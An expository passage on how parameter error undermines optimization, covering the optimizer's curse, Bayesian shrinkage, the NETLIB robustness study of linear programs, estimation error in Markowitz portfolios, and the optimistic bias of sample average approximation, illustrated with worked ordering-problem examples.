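# Robust optimization and stochastic programming as protection against parameter error

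## Estimated data and why optimizing on it disappoints

Robust optimization and stochastic programming are two branches of mathematical optimization. Both deal with decisions that people must make before they know all the numbers that affect the outcome. A power company builds capacity years before it learns how much electricity its customers will use, and a hospital sets the week's operating schedule without knowing how long each operation will last. Planners usually fill the gaps with estimates and let a computer find the best plan. Stochastic programming dates from the 1950s. Robust optimization in its present form took off in the late 1990s, mainly through the work of Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and Laurent El Ghaoui. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) explains that stochastic programming needs a probability distribution for the uncertain data, known or estimated,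 whereas robust optimization needs only a set in which the data lie.

### The model and its numbers

An optimization model consists of a decision x, an objective f that measures how good the decision is, constraints that the decision has to respect, and parameters θ, the numbers that describe the world. Stated as a maximization problem, it reads:

maximize f(x, θ) over x, subject to gⱼ(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every constraint j.

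The planner has only an estimate of θ, taken from past sales, a measurement, a forecast or an expert's guess. The difference between the estimate and the true value is the parameter error. The nominal problem is the model with the estimates treated as exact, and the decision it gives is the nominal solution. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) uses "nominal scenario" in the same sense, for the expected or most typical behaviour of the uncertain data.

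Suppose a seller buys units at 2, sells them at 10, and cannot return leftovers. Demand will be 20, 60 or 100, each with probability one third. If the seller orders x units and demand is D, the profit is 10·min(x, D) − 2x. Average demand is 60, so the nominal problem sets D = 60. Each unit up to the sixtieth then adds 8 to the profit and each further unit loses 2, so the nominal solution is to order 60, with a predicted profit of 480.

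| Units ordered | Profit if demand is 20 | Profit if demand is 60 | Profit if demand is 100 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 60 | 80 | 480 | 480 | 346.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

With 60 units in stock, the seller can earn at most 480. Low demand leaves 40 units unsold and a profit of 80, and high demand can't make up for this because there are no more units to sell. The average profit is therefore 346.7, well short of the prediction. An order of 60 is also not the best choice. Each unit from the sixty-first to the hundredth sells with probability one third, so it brings in 3.33 on average and costs 2. Ordering 100 earns 400 on average, though with a one-in-three chance of earning nothing.

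The seller correctly forecast the average demand, 60. The loss comes from using that average in place of the three possible demands.

The effect of a parameter error depends on where the parameter appears in the model. Suppose the selling price turns out to be 9 and demand is 60. The seller who ordered 60 units earns 420 instead of 480. This is an objective error, because the plan still works but is worth less than predicted. Now suppose the seller has exactly 120 in cash and the purchase price turns out to be 2.20. Sixty units cost 132, so the seller cannot carry out the plan, and the predicted profit no longer means much. This is a constraint error. Borchers (2009) warns of both in a review of the book *Robust Optimization*, where he says that a nominally optimal solution can be practically infeasible or substantially suboptimal. Constraint error is easy to underrate. Optimal plans tend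 to reach the limits of their constraints, as when the seller spends all the cash, so even a small error can make them infeasible. Tests on the public NETLIB library of linear programs have shown this.

### Selecting the highest estimate

The seller's 480 was too high because profit is not proportional to demand. A planner who avoids that mistake, and whose estimate of each option's value is neither too high nor too low on average, will still tend to be disappointed by the option they pick. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even when all the estimates are unbiased.

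The proof takes three lines. Let n options have true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Unbiased means that, averaged over all the errors that could have occurred, each Vᵢ equals its μᵢ. Call the option with the highest estimate k and the option with the highest true value m. The disappointment is Vₖ − μₖ, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, bounds it from below:

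Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ.

The left-hand step holds because no option is worth more than m, and the right-hand step holds because no estimate is higher than Vₖ. Unlike k, option m does not depend on the errors, so its estimate is right on average and the last term averages zero over the errors. The expected disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the errors can give a worse option the highest estimate.

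In Smith and Winkler's simplest example of this disappointment, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, and it averages 0.85. The decision maker therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment grows in proportion to the size of the errors. If a seller chooses among three product lines that each earn 400 on average, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 50, the seller will on average expect about 442 from the chosen line.

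Expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a falling rate. For equally good options, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, according to figures Ben-Haim reprints from the 2006 paper. Correlation between the errors reduces the disappointment. Suppose the estimates for two equally good options are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chosen estimate overstates by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the two estimates are equal, so choosing between them adds no bias and the average disappointment is zero.

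Both effects matter for optimization models. The inequality above does not depend on the number of options, so it covers a linear program with infinitely many feasible plans, provided that the constraints are known and the estimated value of each plan is unbiased. But plans in such a model share parameters, so the errors of similar plans move together. If the estimated price of steel is too high, for example, every plan that sells steel looks too good. The size of the curse therefore depends more on the number of separately estimated parameters than on the number of plans. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the optimism of decisions fitted to a data sample to the same source.

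### A correction to the published figures

Equal true values are the least favourable case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. Smith and Winkler therefore also studied three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same standard normal errors. The numbers they printed were wrong. In Smith and Winkler (2007), their *Correction to* the paper, they put this down to an error in the simulation model and supplied new values. Some of these are:

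| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment still falls as the options move apart, as claimed, but much more slowly than the printed figures suggest. When the options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the printed figures imply that a planner could almost ignore the curse, but the corrected figures give an expected disappointment of more than half a standard deviation. The old figures still appear in later work, for instance in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

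Up to simulation noise, the withdrawn column matches the average gap between the highest estimate and the value of the truly best option. At Δ = 1 that gap is 0.22. The remaining 0.32 of the corrected figure is the value lost by choosing a worse option, which happens in 27 percent of cases. Disappointment thus has two parts, an inflated forecast and an inferior choice, and the withdrawn column seems to have included only the inflated forecast.

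*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists earlier discoveries of this effect: the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize, and the "post-decision surprise" that Harrison and March described in 1984 for managers. The effect is also an instance of regression to the mean, which is why the top scorer on a noisy test can be expected to do worse on the next one.

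### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a value and to weigh it against what one believed beforehand. The planner first writes down a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options are spread, and then a second distribution that describes how far the estimates tend to lie from the true values. Bayes' rule combines the two with the observed estimates into a posterior distribution, and the planner ranks the options by their posterior means. If everything is normal and the errors are independent, with a known prior mean, this amounts to a weighted average:

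posterior mean = α·V + (1 − α)·(prior mean), with α = 1 / (1 + (σ/τ)²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across options. A precise estimate stays close to its original value, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the prior mean.

For example, suppose two options have true values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first estimate has an error of standard deviation 0.5, so α is 0.8. The second has an error of standard deviation 2, so α is 0.2. A planner who picks the higher raw estimate expects 1.00 on average and gets 0.32. A planner who picks the higher posterior mean expects 0.40 and gets 0.40. Shrinkage removes the disappointment and also improves the choice, because the planner now picks the noisy option only if its estimate is more than four times the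 other's.

The second benefit disappears when the estimates are equally noisy and share a common prior. Shrinkage then pulls every estimate toward the prior mean by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so the planner picks the same option as before but, on average, expects less of it. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a decision tree in which someone picks the better-looking of two options at each of many branches. The picks may well be the best that the information allows, but the estimated value of the whole tree is too high. When options differ in how well they have been studied, the choice itself can suffer too, because the curse favours the option about which least is known.

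Choosing an option by its posterior mean does not bias that mean. A reader of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted values are only new estimates and so face the same problem. But the raw estimates are unbiased only when the true values are held fixed and one averages over the estimates that might have come out. The planner instead has the estimates and does not know the true values. A posterior mean is right on average given those estimates. Since the choice depends on nothing else, knowing which option won adds no information, and the expected surprise is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains this argument and proves that ranking by posterior means never yields less on average than ranking by raw estimates.

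Both results depend on the prior being correct. In the earlier example, the three options are all worth zero, so their true spread and the correct α are also zero, and all three adjusted values equal the true value. A planner who thinks that such options typically differ by one standard deviation sets α to one half, expects 0.42 from the winner, and gets zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that planners usually err in this direction, because ignorance makes people choose priors that are wider than the truth, so some of the optimism survives. A prior that is too narrow has the opposite effect and can make the planner overlook an outstanding option. If the planner is unsure where to centre the prior, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the centre as unknown and pulls each estimate toward a mixture of the planner's prior guess and the average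 of all the estimates.

A planner without a prior can still get a forecast with zero expected surprise by choosing with one set of estimates and valuing the chosen option with a second, independent set, though the data kept for the valuation cannot help with the choice. The second set must also be unbiased, and if it isn't, the method can fail unnoticed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the estimated model has a small mean squared error and hardly changes from one dataset to the next, yet the predicted gain from optimizing on it is too high. Splitting the data does not help there, because both halves lead to nearly the same flawed model.

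### From better estimates to protected decisions

Shrinkage addresses error in the objective but does little for error in a constraint. Suppose a planner replaces each uncertain coefficient of a linear constraint with its posterior mean, and the optimal plan leaves no slack in the constraint, as optimal plans often do. If the posterior distribution is continuous and symmetric, the true requirement exceeds the limit half the time, even though the planner used the best available estimate. The plan needs a safety margin, which no improvement in the central estimate can supply.

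Ben-Haim's more basic complaint about the Bayesian remedy is that it doesn't say where the planner should get the probability distributions. Methods that build protection into the decision itself differ in how much they assume the planner knows. Stochastic programming takes a probability distribution for the parameters as given and looks for the decision with the best expected value under it, as the seller does by ordering 100 units. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and requires the plan to remain feasible for every parameter value in a chosen set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, describe it as a method for "uncertain-but-bounded" data. A chance constraint permits failure but limits its probability, for example to 5 percent. Distributionally robust optimization considers a set of probability distributions and picks the decision whose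 expected value is highest under the least favourable of them. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) takes the optimizer's curse as its starting point for this method.

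## How badly uncorrected solutions fail in practice

Protecting a solution against parameter error usually worsens its objective value, so whether protection is worthwhile depends on how badly nominal solutions fail under errors of realistic size. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) measured these failures on 90 linear programs from the NETLIB library. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, describes the library as a standard benchmark for solvers, with about 100 problems of moderate size, mostly of real-world origin.

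### The NETLIB study

NETLIB gives every coefficient as a single number without a margin of error, so the two authors used each number's appearance to decide whether to trust it. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the model, for instance that a unit shipped is a unit received. A coefficient such as −8.598819 more likely describes a technology or a forecast, and nobody knows those to seven digits. Their 2002 survey, *Robust optimization – methodology and applications*, gives the exact rule. In inequality constraints, they treated a coefficient as uncertain unless it equals a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They trusted every coefficient in equality constraints, because an equality with a slightly wrong coefficient almost never holds exactly, and distrusting these would have made nearly any plan fail.

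They solved each problem with the commercial solver CPLEX, kept the plan fixed, and then gave the uncertain coefficients random relative errors of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent. They expressed each violation as a percentage of the constraint's right-hand side. As Delage, in *A short introduction to robust optimization*, explains the measure, a constraint was bad if its violation had more than a 2 percent chance of exceeding 5 percent. Each problem's index was the largest violation among its constraints. These are some of the results:

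| Problem | Bad constraints at 0.01% error | Index at 0.01% error | Index at 0.1% error | Index at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT4 | 42 | 210,000% | 2,100,000% | 21,000,000% |
| PILOTWE | 61 | 12,200% | 122,000% | 1,220,000% |
| D2Q06C | 107 | 1,150% | 11,500% | 115,000% |
| SHARE1B | 1 | 257% | 2,570% | 25,700% |
| 25FV47 | 14 | 16% | 162% | 1,620% |
| AFIRO | 0 | below 5% | 5% | 50% |
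| BRANDY | 0 | below 5% | below 5% | 5% |

With errors of only 0.01 percent, 13 of the 90 plans violated at least one constraint by 50 percent or more. In seven of those, the violation exceeded 100 percent, according to the original table (later summaries give six). Nineteen plans had at least one bad constraint at this error level, and 27 did at 1 percent. The other 63 had none, so most of the models were insensitive to errors of this kind.

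### How a small error breaks PILOT4

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. In their 2009 book *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski print its constraint 372 in full. The constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. In the optimal plan, eight of those variables are nonzero:

| Coefficient | Value of the variable | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104,958.32 | 104,958.32 |
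| −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.83 |
| −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.44 |
| −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.38 |
| −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.87 |
| −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.30 |
| −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.31 |
| −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.80 |

The seven negative products add up to about −104,935. Together with the positive one they leave 23.39, which is just what the constraint demands. The coefficient 1 is presumably exact, but the other seven are uncertain. If each of them is 0.1 percent larger in size than stated, the sum falls by 104.9 and the plan misses the requirement by about 450 percent. For relative errors of at most ε, a plan that leaves no slack in a constraint aᵀx ≥ b can violate it by at most

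ε · Σ|aⱼxⱼ| / |b|,

where the sum runs over the uncertain terms. In constraint 372 the ratio that multiplies ε is about 4,500. For the seller who spends all of 120 in cash on 60 units at a price of 2, the ratio is 1, and a price error of 0.1 percent overspends the budget by 0.1 percent.

Random errors partly offset each other, but this doesn't help much in PILOT4. If the seven errors are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 percent, their combined effect has a standard deviation of about 35, which is one and a half times the requirement. In the book's 1,000 random draws, the constraint failed half the time, and in 18 percent of draws it failed by more than 150 percent. The book's mean violation of 125 percent fits the average over the failed draws, and the average over all draws would be about half that. The 2002 survey gives the same worst case for errors of 0.01 percent, but the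 products in the table yield it only at 0.1 percent. At 0.01 percent, constraint 372 can fail by at most 45 percent, so PILOT4's index of 210,000 percent must come from a different constraint.

These percentages depend on what one divides by. A shortfall of 105 is 450 percent of 23.4 but only 0.1 percent of the 104,958 units on the positive side. An operator might cover the gap with a small extra purchase if the constraint balances what a process makes against what it uses, but the plan is useless if the constraint is a safety limit with no such remedy.

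NETLIB is a set of test problems, not a random sample of the models that firms rely on, so 13 in 90 can't be taken as the failure rate of models in use. The errors are also assumed. A coefficient with many digits may be an exact conversion factor, while a round 0.5 may be a guess. The assumed errors are small compared with the errors in a demand forecast, which can easily be off by 10 percent.

### The cost of repairing the plans

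In the second stage of the study, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions for the problems that had failed. They used two kinds of uncertainty set, which gave similar results. Protecting against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective value by more than 1 percent. They add that the loss stays this small only while the errors are not too large. Bertsimas and Sim later used PILOT4 to test how the objective value worsens as the degree of protection increases.

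Robust solutions probably sacrifice so little of the objective because many linear programs have a large number of nearly optimal plans, and the solver chooses among them based on differences too small to matter. In an example by Delage, a company extracts an active agent from raw material I or II and sells it in drugs. Material II is 0.05 percent cheaper per gram of agent, so the nominal solution uses only that material, with a predicted profit of $8,820. But the agent content of material II may be off by 2 percent, against 0.5 percent for material I. If the content is 2 percent too low, the company can make fewer packs and its profit drops to $6,889, 22 percent less than predicted. The robust solution uses material I instead and guarantees a profit of $8,295.

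Robust solutions can sacrifice more nominal performance when the nominal solution depends on precise cancellation. The 2002 survey describes an antenna of 40 rings, whose weights are chosen to minimize the signal that leaks in unwanted directions. On a scale where the wanted signal is close to 1, the nominal design has a leakage of 0.018 if the weights are exact. With random errors of 0.1 percent in the weights, its leakage over 100 trials was between 97 and 536. The survey's better robust design kept leakage at about 0.065, which is more than three times the nominal figure, but 0.018 was not achievable with weights accurate only to 0.1 percent.

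### Portfolios and error in the objective

All of these failures come from constraints or from physical settings that a builder cannot hit exactly. The best-known case of error in the objective is portfolio choice. In the model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor picks the fraction of wealth wᵢ to put into each asset i:

maximize wᵀμ − (γ/2)·wᵀΣw.

Here μ is the vector of expected returns, Σ contains the variances and covariances of returns, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The investor has to estimate μ and Σ, usually from past returns. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the model's main problem is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates. It puts the most money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated and whose risks they have underestimated. He warned that without constraints on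 the weights, the resulting portfolio can be worse than one that divides the money equally.

Suppose two assets have the same expected return and a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, with a correlation of 0.9, and an investor with risk aversion γ = 3 must invest everything. The best portfolio is half and half. If the investor overestimates the first return by one percentage point, the optimal weights become 92 and 8 percent. An error of this size is ordinary, since even after 25 years of data the estimated difference between the two returns has a standard error of 1.8 points. Yet the lopsided portfolio lowers the investor's risk-adjusted return by only about 0.2 points a year. Best and Grauer (1991) likewise found that, with short sales (negative weights) banned, small changes in expected returns moved the weights a great deal but hardly changed the return and risk of the portfolio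 as a whole.

With many assets, the small losses add up. Suppose the investor knows Σ exactly, can hold a safe asset as well, and estimates the expected returns of N risky assets (in excess of the safe return) by their averages over T periods. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, which is its expected excess return divided by its standard deviation. For normally distributed returns, the expected values are:

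- best achievable value: S² / (2γ)
- value the model predicts: (S² + N/T) / (2γ)
- value the investor gets: (S² − N/T) / (2γ)

The prediction is too high by the same amount as the result is too low, so half of the disappointment comes from an inflated forecast and half from a worse portfolio. An equally weighted portfolio needs no estimates of individual returns. If its Sharpe ratio is S₀ and the investor holds the right total amount of risky assets, it is worth S₀²/(2γ). The optimized portfolio therefore does better only when S² − S₀² exceeds N/T. With 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of S = 0.20 and S₀ = 0.12, this takes 977 months of data, or about 81 years. With ten years of data, the optimized portfolio is worth less on average than the safe asset alone. Errors in Σ would make it do even worse.

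In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal fitted optimized portfolios, including several designed to reduce estimation error, to historical returns and compared their performance on later returns with that of an equally weighted portfolio. None of the optimized portfolios consistently achieved a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights.

### Replies in defence of optimization

Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that the talk of error maximization is hype. When assets are close substitutes, a wrong mix does little harm, and when they are not, errors barely change the mix. The two-asset example supports this. With uncorrelated assets, the same one-point error moves the weights only to 54 and 46 percent, a loss of 0.02 points a year. In a comment on that paper, Michaud (2019) pointed out that its case consists of two examples, one of them a choice among eight country indexes. Michaud has a commercial interest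 in the dispute because he runs a firm that sells portfolio optimizers with a correction for estimation error. Still, the N/T term supports Michaud on one point, because a loss that is negligible for a single pair of assets can exceed the entire benefit of optimization when there are dozens.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington responded to the equal-weights result in 2010. They attributed the poor performance of optimized portfolios not to the optimizer but to expected returns estimated from short samples of recent data. They reported that optimized portfolios did better than equal weights when the expected returns came from longer samples, or even from simple plausible assumptions. This is compatible with the finding of DeMiguel and colleagues, because the investor still needs a better source of expected returns than recent history.

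Constraints on the weights help even when the inputs stay poor. In the two-asset example, an overestimate of three points leads to weights of 175 and −75 percent and costs 1.9 points a year. Banning negative weights holds the portfolio at 100 and 0 percent and cuts the loss to 0.3 points. The drawback is that the ban also applies when the estimate is right.

Other remedies change how the investor uses the estimates. Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, advocate resampling, which generates many artificial return histories, optimizes on each and averages the portfolios. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) regard it as well known that Markowitz's method does not work well in practice, but find that shrinking the estimated covariances improves its performance. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022) protect the portfolio against every vector of expected returns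 in an ellipsoid around the estimates. They show that even simple ellipsoids, which ignore correlation between the errors of different assets, can make the loss in expected return arbitrarily small, but the investor still has to choose the right one. In the 1989 article, Michaud judged optimization superior to many ad hoc methods because it uses information efficiently and combines the portfolio's objectives with the client's constraints, and he never proposed giving it up.

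## Optimistic values from optimizing on a sample

An investor who computes a portfolio from past returns is using a form of sample average approximation (SAA). In general, the planner wants the decision x with the highest expected value E[f(x, ξ)], where ξ stands for the uncertain data. Often nobody can compute this expectation, because the distribution of ξ is unknown or has too many possible outcomes. SAA replaces it with the average over n observations ξ₁, …, ξₙ and maximizes that:

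v̂ₙ = maxₓ (1/n) Σ f(x, ξᵢ).

Khalid and Sturt (2025) write in *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* that organizations use SAA for problems from inventory control to energy planning. They study which products a firm should offer, using a sample in which each observation is one customer's ranking of the products. Their algorithm takes about 18 seconds on a published case with more than 3,000 products and 300 customers, for which the first reported solution took a week of computing. Faster algorithms let a planner use larger samples if a simulation can supply them, but they don't help a planner who has few historical records.

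The number v̂ₙ is an in-sample value, meaning the value of a decision on the data used to choose it. The out-of-sample value is the same decision's value under the true distribution. The true optimum is v* = maxₓ E[f(x, ξ)].

### Why the in-sample value is too high

For any fixed decision x, v̂ₙ is at least as large as the sample average of f(x, ξᵢ), because v̂ₙ is the maximum over all decisions. That sample average equals E[f(x, ξ)] in expectation. Taking x to be the truly best decision gives

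E[v̂ₙ] ≥ v*.

The expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. This is the optimizer's curse again, with estimates that come from a sample.

More data cannot make the bias worse. Take n + 1 observations and leave out one at a time. The average over all n + 1 observations equals the average of the n + 1 leave-one-out averages. A planner who may choose a separate decision for each leave-one-out sample does at least as well, in-sample, as one who must use a single decision for all of them. Hence v̂ₙ₊₁ is at most the average of the leave-one-out optima, and in expectation

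E[v̂ₙ₊₁] ≤ E[v̂ₙ].

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved both results in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*. They credit an independent proof of the second to Vladimir Norkin, Georg Pflug and Andrzej Ruszczyński, whose *A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization* (1996) uses random bounds on optimal values to guide a search. The proofs require independent observations and a known set of feasible decisions, but the objective can have any shape and the decisions can be whole numbers. Mak and colleagues attribute the bias to inside information, since the planner prepares for a few outcomes instead of all that could occur.

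### The ordering problem with a few sampled demands

Suppose the seller from the ordering problem doesn't know that demand is 20, 60 or 100 with equal probability and has observed only one past demand. Under SAA, the seller orders exactly that amount. The in-sample profit is 8 per unit, so it is 160, 480 or 800 depending on the demand observed, and averages 480. But the true expected profits from these orders are 160, 346.7 and 400, which average 302.2.

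With two observed demands, each unit above the smaller demand and up to the larger one sells half the time in the sample. It brings in 5 on average and costs 2, so the seller orders the larger demand. This order covers both observed demands, so in-sample revenue averages 10 · 60 = 600. The order averages 77.8 units and costs 155.6 on average, so the average in-sample profit is 600 − 155.6 = 444.4. Of the nine equally likely pairs, one leads to an order of 20, three to an order of 60 and five to an order of 100, so the order's true value averages 355.6.

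The true optimum, 400, splits the disappointment into an inflated prediction (the in-sample value minus 400) and the loss through a worse order (400 minus the true value). The same calculation for larger samples gives:

| Observed demands | Average in-sample value | Average true value | Inflated prediction | Loss through a worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480.0 | 302.2 | 80.0 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 444.4 | 355.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
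| 4 | 416.8 | 387.2 | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 410.9 | 377.9 | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 404.5 | 390.2 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| 24 | 401.2 | 396.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The in-sample value falls toward 400, as the theorem requires. No such rule holds for the true value, which is lower with six observations than with four. Ordering 100 units pays only if more than a fifth of demands are that high. A sample of four needs only one such demand to justify the order, but a sample of six needs two, so the seller more often orders too little with six observations.

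### How quickly the bias shrinks

In this example, the inflation in the prediction eventually shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, which is faster than in most problems. It arises only from samples in which fewer than a fifth of the demands reach 100, or fewer than a fifth reach 60, and such samples quickly become rare.

Lam and Qian (2018), in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*, restate the general result for objectives that vary smoothly enough with the decision. For large n, √n · (v̂ₙ − v*) behaves like the maximum of Y(x) over all truly optimal decisions x, where the Y(x) are normal variables with mean zero and the same covariances as the values f(x, ξ). If only one decision is optimal, the maximum is a single normal variable with mean zero, so the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n. If several are optimal, the maximum has a positive mean, and the bias shrinks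 only as 1/√n. For three equally good plans whose values are uncorrelated and have standard deviation σ, the bias is about 0.85·σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A unique optimum may not reduce the bias much. Lam and Qian note that the bias can come arbitrarily close to the order 1/√n even when the conditions of the theorem hold. This is likely because a sample can't separate plans whose true values differ by much less than σ/√n, so nearly tied plans behave like tied ones. Uniqueness also affects how a planner can measure the error in v̂ₙ. *Statistical Inference for Scenario-Based Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a simple confidence interval for v*, based on the normal distribution, that is valid if the optimum is unique. If it isn't, the method solves many smaller problems on subsets of the data and measures how much their values vary.

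When the optimum is unique and the expected objective is curved around it, the bias is proportional to 1/n. In this case, the bias also tends to grow with the number of decisions. In the earlier portfolio formulas, for example, it is proportional to N/T, the number of assets divided by the number of periods.

### Bounding the distance from the optimum

A planner with a candidate decision x̂ may want to know how much the best decision could improve on it. This optimality gap is v* − E[f(x̂, ξ)]. The planner can estimate the value of x̂ from fresh data, but v* is unknown. The bias of SAA is useful here because v̂ₙ is too high on average, which gives an upper bound on v*. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) estimates this bound by averaging v̂ₙ over several samples and adding a margin for sampling error.

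Mak and colleagues improved on this by computing both parts of the gap from the same sample:

Gₙ = maxₓ (1/n) Σ f(x, ξᵢ) − (1/n) Σ f(x̂, ξᵢ).

Gₙ is never negative, and its expected value is at least the true gap. Sharing the sample also makes the estimate steadier, since a lucky draw raises both terms. The planner repeats the calculation on m independent batches and computes the mean Ḡ and standard deviation s of the results. With confidence of about 1 − α, the gap is at most

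Ḡ + t · s/√m,

where t is the 1 − α quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The batches have to be new, because on the sample that produced x̂, Gₙ is zero by construction.

Suppose the seller wants to check an order of 60, which has a true optimality gap of 53.3. With 30 batches of 24 simulated demands, Ḡ averages 54.5 and the 95 percent bound is typically about 66. With batches of only two demands, Ḡ averages 97.8. Batches this small can also cast doubt on the optimal order of 100, whose estimated gap averages 44.4 even though its true gap is zero.

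Thirty batches is a common choice. Mak and colleagues used 30 on four test problems with up to 10⁷⁰ possible outcomes. Batches of 25 draws were enough for three of them, but the fourth, a telecommunications network, needed far larger ones. *Data-Driven Sample Average Approximation with Covariate Information* (2022) uses 30 batches of 1,000 draws and adds 2.462 standard errors for a 99 percent bound. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, review a version that solves about 30 problems. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) mentions later variants that need only one or two batches. With a single batch, however, the spread must be estimated from one computed solution, and Lam and Qian warn that this is unreliable if several nearly optimal decisions have very different variances.

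This is easy when a simulation supplies the data, but a planner with a fixed number of records has to divide them into batches. Many small batches give a loose bound, while a few large ones give an unreliable margin. Lam and Qian avoid dividing the data by using a bootstrap method, which repeatedly draws k of the n observations at random, solves SAA on each draw and averages the optimal values. Because the draws overlap, the margin shrinks with the total number of observations rather than the number of batches. If the objective varies smoothly with the decision, k can be nearly as large as n, but otherwise it has to stay below about √n, which loosens the bound. The method also requires solving a great many optimization problems.

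### Correcting the reported value

Planners often want to know what the chosen plan is worth. Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of this value, but the plan tends to be worse because less data is used to choose it. If the seller with two observed demands uses one to choose the order and the other to compute the profit, the reported value averages 302.2. This is correct for that order, but an order based on both demands would have been worth 355.6.

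Cross-validation uses every observation for both optimization and evaluation. It holds out each part of the data in turn, averages the held-out results and then computes the final plan from all the data. For the seller with two demands, the cross-validation estimate is also 302.2 on average, which is 53.3 too low for the final plan, while the in-sample value is 88.9 too high. Holding out one observation at a time keeps this underestimate small in larger samples but requires solving n extra optimization problems.

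The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* of Garud Iyengar, Henry Lam and Tianyu Wang estimates the bias with a formula instead. For SAA without binding constraints, stated for maximization, it is

corrected value = v̂ₙ − (1/n) · tr(H⁻¹J).

H is the curvature of the average objective at the chosen decision, J measures how strongly single observations pull the decision in different directions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each observation pulls the decision toward what would have suited that observation. The in-sample value includes the gain from this fit as if it were performance, and the correction subtracts it. In the portfolio problem with known covariances, H is γΣ and J is Σ, so the correction is N/(γT). This equals the amount by which the prediction is inflated plus the loss from choosing a worse portfolio. Constraints reduce the correction because they limit how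 far the data can move the decision.

The method requires solving only one optimization problem, and the error that remains is small compared with 1/n. One test used it to choose how much protection against estimation error to build into a portfolio, with 40 assets and 100 observations. The in-sample value overstated the performance of every setting and five-fold cross-validation understated it, while the corrected value identified the best setting. But the formula requires a curved objective, so it doesn't apply directly to linear objectives or to the ordering problem with three possible demands, where expected profit has a kink at 100 units. The correction also doesn't change the chosen decision, unlike methods that add a penalty before optimizing.

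### When a model fills in missing outcomes

In the ordering problem, one observed demand shows what every possible order would have earned. Many datasets are less informative. A hospital's records, for example, show how patients fared only under the treatment they received. To value a new plan, analysts often train a model to predict the missing outcomes, then optimize on the predictions and report the predicted gain.

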